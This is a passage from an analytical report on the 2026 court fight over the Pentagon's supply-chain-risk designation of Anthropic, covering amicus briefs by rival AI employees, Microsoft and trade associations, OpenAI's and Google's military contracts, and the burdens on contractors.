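Engineers are well placed to judge how easily a model can combine records, but their expertise gives them no special authority on the political question of whether the government should be free to do so. Irpan was open about this, saying he would accept a less efficient government if the inefficiency protected civil liberties, though not if it came from outdated software. Someone who cares more about catching spies or terrorists could accept his account of the technology and still reach the opposite conclusion. People relied on the protection they got from their records being scattered, even though, as such a person might point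 out, it was a side effect that nobody designed as a safeguard. AI could remove that protection without a vote in Congress.

### Contracts where there is no law

The employees' broadest argument was that "in the absence of public law", the contractual and technological requirements that developers impose on their AI systems are "a vital safeguard against their catastrophic misuse", as Zeff reported. If legislators have not written rules for a dangerous use, the company that built the system may be the only party able to restrict it, and a government that punishes the company for doing so removes a protection without replacing it.

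The protection these requirements give depends on where the model runs. The federal court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the public version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and requires users to accept a policy that prohibits certain uses. In sworn evidence, the company said it needed the policy because "technical safeguards alone cannot prevent all dangerous uses".

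Anthropic had far less control on the Pentagon's classified networks, which are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection. It could shape the model's behavior before delivery, but after that it depended on the department to keep its contractual promises. A written prohibition can still influence officials who take contracts seriously, and a breach might have legal consequences if it became known. But if the developer can't check compliance, the prohibition is a weak defense against officials determined to ignore it.

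This argument is also in some tension with the employees' advice to change suppliers. If the Pentagon could replace Claude with a similar model that had no such restrictions, Anthropic's limits would keep Anthropic out of the prohibited uses without preventing them. The limits can work as a public safeguard only if the other leading developers keep similar ones. That gave employees of OpenAI and Google a reason to care about a competitor's contract, and the open letter asked their own leaders to refuse the same uses. The penalty mattered beyond Anthropic for the same reason, since it showed every other developer how it might be penalized for keeping such a limit.

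An obvious objection is that voters did not choose Anthropic to make military policy. The employees partly answered it with the words "in the absence of public law", which imply that a company's rules are a substitute until legislators act. They thought developers should set the rules in the meantime, but a defender of the Pentagon could reply that when Congress has not prohibited something, elected officials and the people they appoint are entitled to decide.

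### From the March brief to the June brief

The employees filed their first brief on 9 March, before they could have read the government's main justification, the Michael memorandum. Anthropic itself did not receive the memorandum until the government answered its motion, which the Northern District of California had required by 17 March. When the employees called the designation arbitrary, the public evidence of the government's reasons consisted largely of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and officials' remarks to the press. The memorandum's explanation turned out to be thin, at least in Lin's view, but the employees were partly lucky in this. Their April brief in Washington was no longer than the March one and probably did not respond to the memorandum either.

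By the time the employees wrote in June, Lin's injunction was in force and the most alarming threat to the industry had receded. At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer had conceded that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Anthropic was now asking for a final ruling that the government had acted unlawfully.

According to Briseño, the employees told the court in June that autonomous lethal weapons used without human oversight pose several risks. They said this to support Anthropic's argument that the government had acted arbitrarily in finding the company a national security risk. In March, their warnings about competitiveness and debate had been relevant to the public interest. The public interest had no direct role in June, so their technical arguments became more useful.

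Those arguments bear on the legality of the designation because the government treated Anthropic's insistence on its limits as a warning sign. If engineers at competing companies would want the same limits, Anthropic's insistence has an ordinary explanation and is weaker evidence that the company might sabotage a military system. The technical arguments have little bearing on other points in Michael's memorandum, such as whether Anthropic used the negotiations for publicity and what its executives said about a military operation.

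### How much the signatories could know

The signatories worked at two of the few companies that build models comparable to Claude. Many would have known from experience how such models behave in testing and how they fail, and a judge has few better sources for that knowledge outside the parties.

The employees could not see the classified deployment, however, and knew even less than Anthropic about how the military was using Claude or how well it performed. Their claims were about AI systems in general and could not contradict specific evidence about Claude.

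They also depended on the press for the history of the dispute. Irpan listed three conflicting accounts of how it began: the missile defense question, the phrase about bulk data, and reports that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its model in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. He thought the differences did not matter, because in every account the government wanted weaker limits, Anthropic refused, and the designation followed. That reasoning is enough to support an objection to the size of the penalty, but it answers the government less well, because the government cited Anthropic's questions about an active operation as one of its reasons for distrust.

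Many readers found the brief persuasive because its signatories worked for competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. This is a fair point about the OpenAI employees, whose company had just made its own deal with the Pentagon. It is less clear for the Google employees, whose company competes with Anthropic but also owns a large stake in it.

The employees also wrote that the concerns behind Anthropic's limits were widely accepted in their scientific community "as requiring some kind of response", according to Newswav. Their 37 signatures do not establish what the whole profession believes, and neither do the 900 on the open letter, since those people chose to sign. But the claim was modest, because a researcher could agree that these uses of AI call for some response and still prefer a law, a military testing standard or a different contract. The signatories wrote only for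 themselves, so they could not promise that OpenAI or Google would hold to the limits they were defending.

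## Where did OpenAI and Google stand as companies?

Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have filed a brief in its own name in either court. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation but reached a new agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced it. Google said much less, and in April it too agreed to let the military use its models for classified work.

Some news coverage named the companies themselves as filers. Gizmodo's headline said Google and OpenAI had filed, though the article correctly described 37 individuals. Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* listed Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as having filed, but only Microsoft has a known brief. That mistake may come from the joint brief filed by trade associations supporting Anthropic, some of which have Google, Amazon and Apple as members. TechNet, one of the associations, presented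 the brief as the work of "a broad coalition representing the entire technology sector". An association can file without every member's agreement, so the brief is weak evidence of what Google thought.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have filed a brief as a company, though gaps in the San Francisco docket leave a little room for doubt. A brief from either would have been major news, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* mentioned none when it listed Microsoft and the 37 employees among the March filers. In August, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California attributed the employees' updated brief to "38 individuals", one more than in March, rather than to their employers.

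### OpenAI's deal of 27 February

OpenAI was already a military supplier. It had banned military uses of its technology until 2024, but in 2025 it announced a Pentagon contract with a $200 million ceiling. The uses it gave as examples were mostly administrative, such as improving health care for service members and analyzing purchasing data. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported that the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI also covered "warfighting" and military intelligence. Its source was more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing for public records.

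Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that, a week before the break, a senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would agree to "all lawful use", the terms Anthropic was resisting. Other people familiar with the matter doubted it.

On the afternoon of 27 February, just after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff at a meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a set of technical, policy and human controls between the model and its users (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). If the model refused a task, he said, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Altman announced the agreement on X a few hours later.

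The next day, OpenAI published its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits.

The contract wording in the same statement is more qualified. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which is essentially the clause Anthropic refused. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it would not prohibit a weapon that department policy allowed to operate without human control. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but similarly ties this limit to a list of existing laws and directives.

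OpenAI had two answers to this weakness. First, it said the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published wording does date the main weapons directive, but the phrase "Department policy" has no date. Second, OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, and it argued that fully autonomous weapons need a model on an "edge" device, meaning a computer in or near equipment such as a drone. The cloud restriction is a real obstacle but perhaps not a complete one, because, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) pointed out, cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to control or cut off.

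Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Consistent with this, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own language, but that Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it considered that necessary. This evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic named similar limits but disagreed about whether a contract tied to existing law would protect them.

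### The amendments and what remains hidden

OpenAI changed the agreement within days. On 2 March it added a sentence that prohibits the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and another that extends the ban to deliberate tracking with personal information bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

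The sentence about purchased data matters because Anthropic's own talks reportedly failed over the analysis of bulk data. If so, the department gave OpenAI a written limit on the same subject three days after blacklisting Anthropic. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still do not rule out the accidental collection that Anthropic had worried about.

Altman admitted that OpenAI had moved too fast. He wrote that it had been trying to calm the dispute, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He had already conceded over the weekend that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026).

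Outsiders still cannot check most of the agreement. The Intercept obtained a version dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The same version allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

In another document, the Pentagon requested a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would be hard to reconcile with what Altman told his staff. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the language. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI accepted.

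### Did OpenAI take over Anthropic's contract?

OpenAI and Anthropic had separate Pentagon contracts, although people often describe OpenAI as having taken over Anthropic's. In 2025 the Pentagon made four similar agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It amended OpenAI's agreement on 27 February 2026. OpenAI had signed a document about an earlier expansion on 6 February, three weeks before the break with Anthropic.

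Anthropic's immediate losses were mostly in civilian government. In August 2025 it had agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. On 27 February the GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, ordered Anthropic to stop work. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not give OpenAI any of this business.

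In early March, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was still in effect and that Claude was the only model deployed on classified networks, because OpenAI's and xAI's models were not ready. The Intercept cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that U.S. Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban.

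Much of this use went through Palantir, a defense contractor that supplies Maven, a system for analyzing military data and identifying targets. Maven stayed in place, but the models inside it changed. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and had finished moving Maven months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael had led the case against Anthropic, so his account of users' preferences is not neutral.

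OpenAI therefore replaced Anthropic in some military work, but shared that work with competitors. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If he meant it, the department would have had a reason to bring in OpenAI even if Anthropic had stayed.

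### OpenAI's objection to the designation

In its February statement, OpenAI said the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that it had made this position clear to the government. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic. It called the situation "a very bad way" to begin the next phase of cooperation between the government and AI developers.

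Microsoft (2026) cited OpenAI's statement in its amicus brief, but OpenAI did not take its objection to court. OpenAI's new contract gave it an obvious reason to avoid a public fight with the department. The risk may have been smaller than it looked, since Microsoft filed in March and was still one of the eight companies in the May announcement, but OpenAI could not have known that at the time.

OpenAI could have usefully told the courts that, by its own description, it would have more continuing control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude. Michael's memorandum had warned that a supplier could change a model during an operation, although Anthropic had no access to Claude after delivery. The classified version had a monitoring tool that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. OpenAI said it would run its own safety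 systems, update the classifiers (programs that detect prohibited uses), and keep its own cleared staff involved.

The department could reply that it trusted OpenAI and did not trust Anthropic, but that distinction would depend on the suppliers' conduct, not on the technical danger. One of OpenAI's national security officials also linked the break to conduct. According to Goldman's source, the official told the staff meeting on 27 February that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly with blog posts that "the department got upset about".

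### Amodei's leaked memo

Within hours of OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo that called OpenAI's arrangements "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said as "straight up lies". He also wrote that the government was hostile to Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had refused to give up its limits. The news site The Information published the memo on 4 March.

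Calling OpenAI's contract "safety theater" was partly fair, because its first published wording added little to existing law. The label was less fair to the technical safeguards. OpenAI said it could independently verify whether the department was respecting its red lines, which Anthropic could not do. If OpenAI's safeguards work as the company described, they could be stronger than Anthropic's, but nobody outside the arrangement has been able to test whether they do.

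Fortune (2026) reported that the memo drew criticism from several people who had broadly sympathized with Anthropic, and that Amodei apologized. Nolan reported that Altman responded indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The employees filed their brief a few days later, so the OpenAI signatories were supporting a company whose chief executive had just accused their employer of lying.

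The government later cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that officials knew of the memo when Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, the day before the memo became public. It cannot explain the original decision, though it may be part of why relations did not recover.

### Google's interests and its April deal

Google had reasons both to help Anthropic and to stay quiet. Its Gemini models compete with Claude, but it also owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The AI Report's *Major Tech Firms Back Anthropic in Lawsuit* put Google's investment at more than $3 billion. After the designation, Google assured customers that they could still use Claude for work unrelated to defense. This protected its cloud business, but Google has made no known public statement on whether the designation was lawful.

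Google had also been moving back toward military work. In February 2025 it dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance, and later that year it signed one of the four Pentagon agreements. On 27 April 2026 it amended that contract to cover classified work. The company confirmed the amendment in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), but much of what the public knows about the terms comes from an anonymous source.

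According to that source, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that the two sides also agreed the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no veto over how the government uses the technology. If the report is accurate, Google accepted what Anthropic had rejected, a broad permission with limits that the supplier cannot enforce.

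Congress could not easily check these arrangements either. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" in its AI agreements.

### What the open letters asked for

Employees of both companies had tried to prevent this outcome. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared before Hegseth's deadline, while the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. The signatories wrote, "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomously killing people without human oversight.

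They reasoned that a company refusing alone might lose the work to a competitor, but if all the leading developers refused, the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives. However, xAI had already agreed to supply Grok for classified systems. Even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all refused, the department would still have had one supplier, though perhaps not the one it wanted most.

By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The organizers said they verified signatures but let people remain anonymous. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March and later approached 1,000. The signers were a small share of each company's workforce, since Google's parent company Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI somewhat fewer than 10,000. But many Alphabet employees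 don't work on AI, so the share among people who build the models was probably higher.

More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, who later signed the amicus brief. They wanted Google to apply Anthropic's two limits to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. At OpenAI, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She said that spying on Americans without court supervision and letting weapons kill without human approval were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

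The first letter failed to produce a common front, since OpenAI made its deal the next day. It is less clear whether OpenAI also ignored the signatories' demand about specific uses. The company maintained that its agreement prohibited both uses, but critics could point out that the agreement depended on existing law.

Google's staff tried again in April, when more than 560 of them published a letter hours before news of the classified deal broke, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported. The letter, which soon had more than 600 signatories, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the agreement, but Google had already signed it, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, defended the decision, according to Miller (2026) in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. In 2018, similar objections had helped persuade Google not to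 renew its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyze drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over that work.

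## Why did Microsoft and the technology trade associations side with Anthropic?

Microsoft filed a brief in its own name, unlike OpenAI and Google. Its reasons were mostly practical, since it sold the Pentagon products that included Claude and the designation might force it to rebuild them. The trade associations worried more broadly that the department might give the same designation to any supplier whose contract terms it disliked. None of them put much effort into defending Anthropic's two usage limits.

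### Microsoft asked for a pause

In its brief of 10 March, Microsoft asked Judge Lin only for a temporary restraining order, which would let suppliers keep using Claude under their existing contracts while she considered Anthropic's case. Microsoft did not ask her to declare the designation unlawful, and it accepted that the designation might eventually stand.

Microsoft objected first to the timing. Trump and Hegseth had given the military six months to stop using Claude, but the formal designation took effect immediately and gave contractors no transition period. Microsoft wanted suppliers to have the same delay. It warned that otherwise they would have to alter products the military was already using, which could "hamper U.S. warfighters at a critical point in time".

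Microsoft overstated this contrast. It did not mention that a few days earlier Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, had issued instructions giving contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied. Microsoft may still have been right about the pressure, because officials were making contractors start within days or weeks, according to the April brief by Industry Trade Associations (2026).

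Microsoft also warned of the burden on suppliers. Section 3252 covers national security systems, which by law include systems that contractors run for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. Microsoft feared that officials might exclude any product that used Claude or merely made it available. Every supplier would have to search its products for Claude, which could delay the department's purchases of technology for these systems. A supplier that found it would have to rebuild the product and show that the new version still met the contract. If nothing could replace Claude, the supplier might need a waiver.

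Microsoft's account is believable, but the company did not say how many of its Pentagon contracts involved Claude or which products it would have to rebuild.

The vagueness of the orders also worried Microsoft. It could not tell whether suppliers could use Claude for work incidental to a military contract, or how other agencies would interpret the designation. It had almost no precedent to consult, having found only one earlier public order under a related part of the 2018 procurement law, against the foreign software company Acronis. Technology companies build their products from one another's parts, so if the government can suddenly ban one part, a company has to consider which of its other partners might be next. Some companies might decide that government work is not worth the risk.

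Microsoft itself kept working with the Pentagon, but a company of its size can absorb a risk that would keep a smaller one away.

Microsoft mainly wanted a pause so that Anthropic and the department could negotiate. It wrote that the two sides appeared to agree "on core issues" and that other companies had recently reached new terms with the department, citing OpenAI's agreement as its example. That agreement was good evidence that the department was willing to make a deal. After Amodei's "safety theater" memo, though, it was weak evidence that Anthropic would sign one too.

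### What Microsoft left out

Microsoft did not make a free speech argument, although the free speech coalition and the OpenAI and Google employees had raised the issue in court the day before. Microsoft mentioned only briefly that Section 3252 concerns threats from an "adversary".

Microsoft had a sound legal reason to concentrate on costs, since they bore directly on the public interest. It also had a commercial reason not to argue retaliation, which would have meant accusing a major customer of punishing a critic. Three days later the same law firm included a short First Amendment section in the trade associations' brief, so leaving the argument out was probably Microsoft's choice and not its lawyers' general view of the case.

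The tone of the brief fits this explanation. Microsoft praised the administration's AI policy, quoted its AI Action Plan, and said it believed the government respected Microsoft's position that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or to "start a war without human control". The limit on starting a war is narrower than Anthropic's limit, because a drone that chose and attacked its own targets in a war already under way would break Anthropic's rule but not Microsoft's.

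### What a contractor would have to do

Suppose a company sells the Army software that helps mechanics find faults in trucks. When a mechanic types in a question, the software sends it to Claude and displays the answer. This company would face the rules and deadlines that Industry Trade Associations described to the D.C. Circuit in April.

The company's lawyers first have to work out which designation applies. The Section 3252 designation covers only sensitive systems, so it might not apply to software for repairing trucks. The Section 4713 designation is harder to avoid because the clause that puts it into effect appears in nearly all government contracts and covers anything the company uses to perform the work.

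The answer to Microsoft's question about incidental use also depends on which statute applies. The Northern District of California noted that the rules under Section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". Section 4713 expressly includes products with "embedded or incidental" information technology.

Next, the company has to find every use of Claude. The call to Claude in the product is easy to find, but the company's engineers may also have used Claude to write other parts of the program, test it, or check it against the government's security standards. The associations said the question was "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" rather than whether a contractor had sold Claude to the department.

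Then the company has to replace Claude. A different model will answer the mechanics' questions differently, so engineers must adjust the software, compare the new answers with the old ones and repeat the security checks. The associations reported that some members would need at least six months to put an equally secure replacement in place. Code that Claude wrote earlier is a separate problem, because the company may not be able to identify it.

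Meanwhile, under Davies's instructions, the official in charge of the company's Army contract has 30 days to notify the company of the ban. The company must explain how it will reduce the risk, wait for the department to amend the contract, and then change its product. If the new model is slower or less accurate, the two sides may also have to renegotiate the performance the company promised.

Procurement rules normally let a contractor request a waiver, but Davies prohibited waivers. Only she could grant a temporary exemption, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and an office inside the department, not the contractor, had to apply for it.

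At the end, the company must state in writing that it has fully complied on this and every other affected contract. If the notice arrives on the 30th of the 180 days, the company has about five months left, too little for a six-month rebuild. It may also have to sign without knowing whether some of its older code came from Claude, which is arguably worse than the expense because engineering can't remove that uncertainty.

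Lin's injunction of 26 March would have spared this company little of the work, because it left the Section 4713 designation in force.

### Who the trade associations speak for

On 4 March, before the dispute reached court, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Business Software Alliance wrote to Trump, urging him to drop Anthropic's supply-chain risk label. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that groups representing companies such as Google and Apple warned him of "unintended consequences" for the industry. TechNet, CCIA and SIIA later signed an amicus brief with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), but the Business Software Alliance did not.

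TechNet said the four associations together represent "hundreds of technology companies", many of them government contractors. TechNet itself has more than 100 member companies, from startups to some of the largest in the world, and SIIA has nearly 400, including software companies, data firms and digital publishers. These counts may overlap, since a company can belong to several associations. CCIA's members employ more than 1.6 million people, and ITI gave no figure.

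In their March brief, the Industry Trade Associations objected to how the Department of War (DoW) had treated a supplier that refused its terms. They said they were not in court to defend Anthropic's contract positions or "to second-guess DoW's requirements", and they accepted that the department could choose its suppliers and the terms on which it bought.

Microsoft and the trade associations reasoned that companies pay for staff security clearances and system certifications before they earn anything from the government because they expect fixed rules. Under those rules, officials must give a company reasons and a chance to respond before excluding it. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance and the highest federal certification for unclassified cloud services, yet it received no findings and no opportunity to respond before the restrictions began. Other companies would conclude that their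 own investments were also at risk.

The associations also reported harm that had already happened, including terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and confusion over how to comply. Much of the confusion came from Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. It was unclear, for example, whether a cloud platform that worked with the military could still offer Claude to customers with no connection to defense, a question in which Google had an obvious interest as a reseller of Claude.

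### How their case changed between courts

In April the associations first had to help show that the D.C. Circuit could hear the case. Under the 2018 law, a company can petition the court after the department takes a "covered procurement action", such as excluding a supplier from a purchase or a subcontract. If the department had issued only a general finding, the judges might have had nothing to review. The Industry Trade Associations replied that the department had already canceled contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use the company, and that their own members were receiving demands to remove Claude. The contractors' experience thus supported the argument that the court could hear the case, as well as showing that the designation was costly.

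They also made an argument about commercial terms. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy ordinary commercial products wherever practicable, because this is faster and cheaper than commissioning special ones. Such products normally come with the seller's standard terms, which in Anthropic's case included its usage policy. If a disagreement over standard terms can get a company blacklisted, others that sell this way have reason to worry about their own terms.

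That is a fair point about the penalty, but it does not show that the department had to accept Anthropic's terms. A preference for commercial products does not require the department to buy one with a condition the military considers unworkable, as the associations had conceded in March.

In their other new argument, the associations compared the designation with debarment, the formal procedure for barring a contractor from government work. A company facing debarment gets notice and a chance to respond, and regulations forbid officials from using debarment as punishment. The associations thought the department had achieved nearly the same result without those protections. The government answered that it had not debarred Anthropic, but had only kept the company's software out of work for the department.

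In June the Industry Trade Associations adapted much of this brief for Judge Lin, who was considering the narrower Section 3252. In April they had argued that contractors faced so much work because the Section 4713 clauses reached so broadly. This time they stressed that Congress had meant Section 3252 for sensitive military systems, and complained that the department had applied it to all its purchases. They also added a warning that officials might demand changes to a seller's terms after signing a contract, which would turn a standard product into a custom one.

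The adaptation left one serious weakness. The associations told Lin in June that the department was "now effectuating" the Section 3252 designation in its contracts and that members were spending heavily to comply. But she had blocked that designation in March, so any costs members were still incurring probably came from the Section 4713 designation. Costs from before the block were still relevant to her decision, but the associations did not separate them from the later ones.

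### Small developers and costs they cannot recover

ACT | The App Association represents software developers, most of them small businesses. In *Motion of ACT* (2026), the March filing that contains its proposed brief for the D.C. Circuit, the group argued that such companies rarely have legal departments to interpret unclear orders or money to replace their software when a supplier loses favor. It said that even if a court later overturned the ban, developers would already have paid to change their tools, and those costs would "never be reimbursed".

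This adds to Microsoft's account because small contractors have fewer choices than large ones. A large contractor might build two versions of a product or ask the department for a contract change. If Anthropic won six months later, a small contractor would not recover the money it had already spent.

ACT gave several examples from conversations with members. In one, a two-person startup used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write all the software that tests its logistics product for a defense contractor. In another, a contractor's developer relied on more than 800 open-source packages, software that other people write and share freely, and could not know whether Claude had helped with any of them. In a third, a supplier used a project management tool from a vendor that had rebuilt the interface with Claude Code.

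The group, now called the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), returned to the subject in San Francisco in June. It explained that tracing is difficult because code from Claude Code and code from a person are the same plain text. It also asked whether an engineer has conducted "commercial activity with Anthropic" if she pastes faulty code into Claude, learns what is wrong and writes the correction herself.

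These examples show how far a literal ban could reach, but not that the department intended to enforce it that broadly. Nothing in ACT's briefs suggests that officials had pursued a contractor over a volunteer's open-source code. By June, ACT had acknowledged that the department's lawyer told Lin that Hegseth's statement imposed no obligations by itself, but said the statement had confused businesses anyway. That is likely, since a small supplier's customers may drop a risky tool without waiting for a lawyer's opinion.

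ACT's argument fit the San Francisco case better than the Washington one, because much of its Washington brief addressed Hegseth's ban, which Anthropic challenged only before Lin. The brief's examples about subcontractors and open-source code still applied to the Section 4713 designation, but its examples about the ban did not.

### The evidence that contractors suffered

The Northern District of California found it undisputed that defense contractors with Claude in their products had begun to reassess their reliance on Anthropic before the March injunction, and that many were looking to end it. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's side, but the government did not contest it. Microsoft and the associations were therefore right that the designation and Hegseth's ban disrupted other companies.

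The size of the disruption is much less certain. The associations did not name an affected company, count the terminated contracts or estimate the cost in any of their three briefs. They used almost the same sentence about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships in March, April and June, and Lin later quoted the June version. Nobody could have expected precise figures in March, less than two weeks after the designation, but by June the associations had had three months to survey their members.

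Some members may have feared retaliation if they were named, but an association could have told the court, without naming anyone, how many members had received removal notices, how many had asked for exemptions, and how many had lost work. ACT's examples were more vivid than anything in the associations' briefs, but they also didn't show how many developers were in each situation.

It is also hard to tell what caused contractors to act, because they were reacting simultaneously to Trump's order, Hegseth's ban, two designations and a good deal of press coverage. A company that dropped Claude in early March might have done so because of the ban, which the judges in Washington were not reviewing.

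### Microsoft's financial interest

Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures, if left fully in place, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That would have lowered the value of Microsoft's investment and made Anthropic less certain to pay for the computing it had agreed to buy.

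In its brief, Microsoft disclosed "a close business relationship" with Anthropic and said it put Anthropic's technology into products for the department. It did not mention the investment or the Azure commitment. Both were public, but a judge who read only the brief would not have learned that Microsoft had billions of dollars depending on the outcome.

This interest does not discredit everything Microsoft wrote. Microsoft knows what removing Claude would require because it is a contractor with Claude in its products. That makes it a better witness on the subject than a company that had never used Claude, which would have been more neutral but had little to tell the court.

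Microsoft's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason to exaggerate the costs, present Anthropic as a reasonable negotiating partner and describe its own losses as a danger to the whole economy. Microsoft offered almost no detail that others could check. A sworn statement listing the affected contracts and the hours needed to rebuild each product would have been persuasive despite the investment. Without such evidence, the brief is still good support for the claim that removing Anthropic's technology takes time, which is plausible given how the technology works, but it does little to support Microsoft's prediction of "broad negative ramifications" for American business.

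Microsoft also had reasons not to file. It was a major shareholder in OpenAI, which could gain from Anthropic's exclusion, and filing risked some of the Pentagon goodwill that its own contracts depended on. The brief's modest request and friendly tone reduced that risk, so the brief is better evidence that Microsoft wanted to protect its existing products than that it was ready to fight the department over Anthropic's principles.

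The associations had a less direct interest. Nearly all technology companies sell under terms that restrict what customers may do, so even members that compete with Anthropic and might have welcomed its exclusion had a stake in the case. After the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned defense contractors that the decision undermined their "commercial contracting autonomy". It said that a supplier acting openly and without any hostile purpose could now become a supply chain risk by enforcing restrictions in its own contract.

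## Was Anthropic punished for protected speech?

Microsoft left free speech out of its brief, and the trade associations gave it only a short section. But in August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on that ground, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. A month later the D.C. Circuit rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

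The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and its four coalition partners, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, made the fullest amicus argument on this question. They filed a joint brief on the day Anthropic sued and updated it in June. They argued that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, that it had used threats to make the company change its product, and that the penalties affected business unrelated to the contract. These claims depend on different facts, and some are much stronger than others.

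### Claude's safeguards as expression

The coalition first argued that Claude itself is "fundamentally expressive" because it works by exchanging words and ideas with its users. People at Anthropic decide what the model will and will not say when they choose its training data and write Claude's constitution, a statement of its values. On this view, an official who demands that Anthropic remove safeguards is telling the company what to say.

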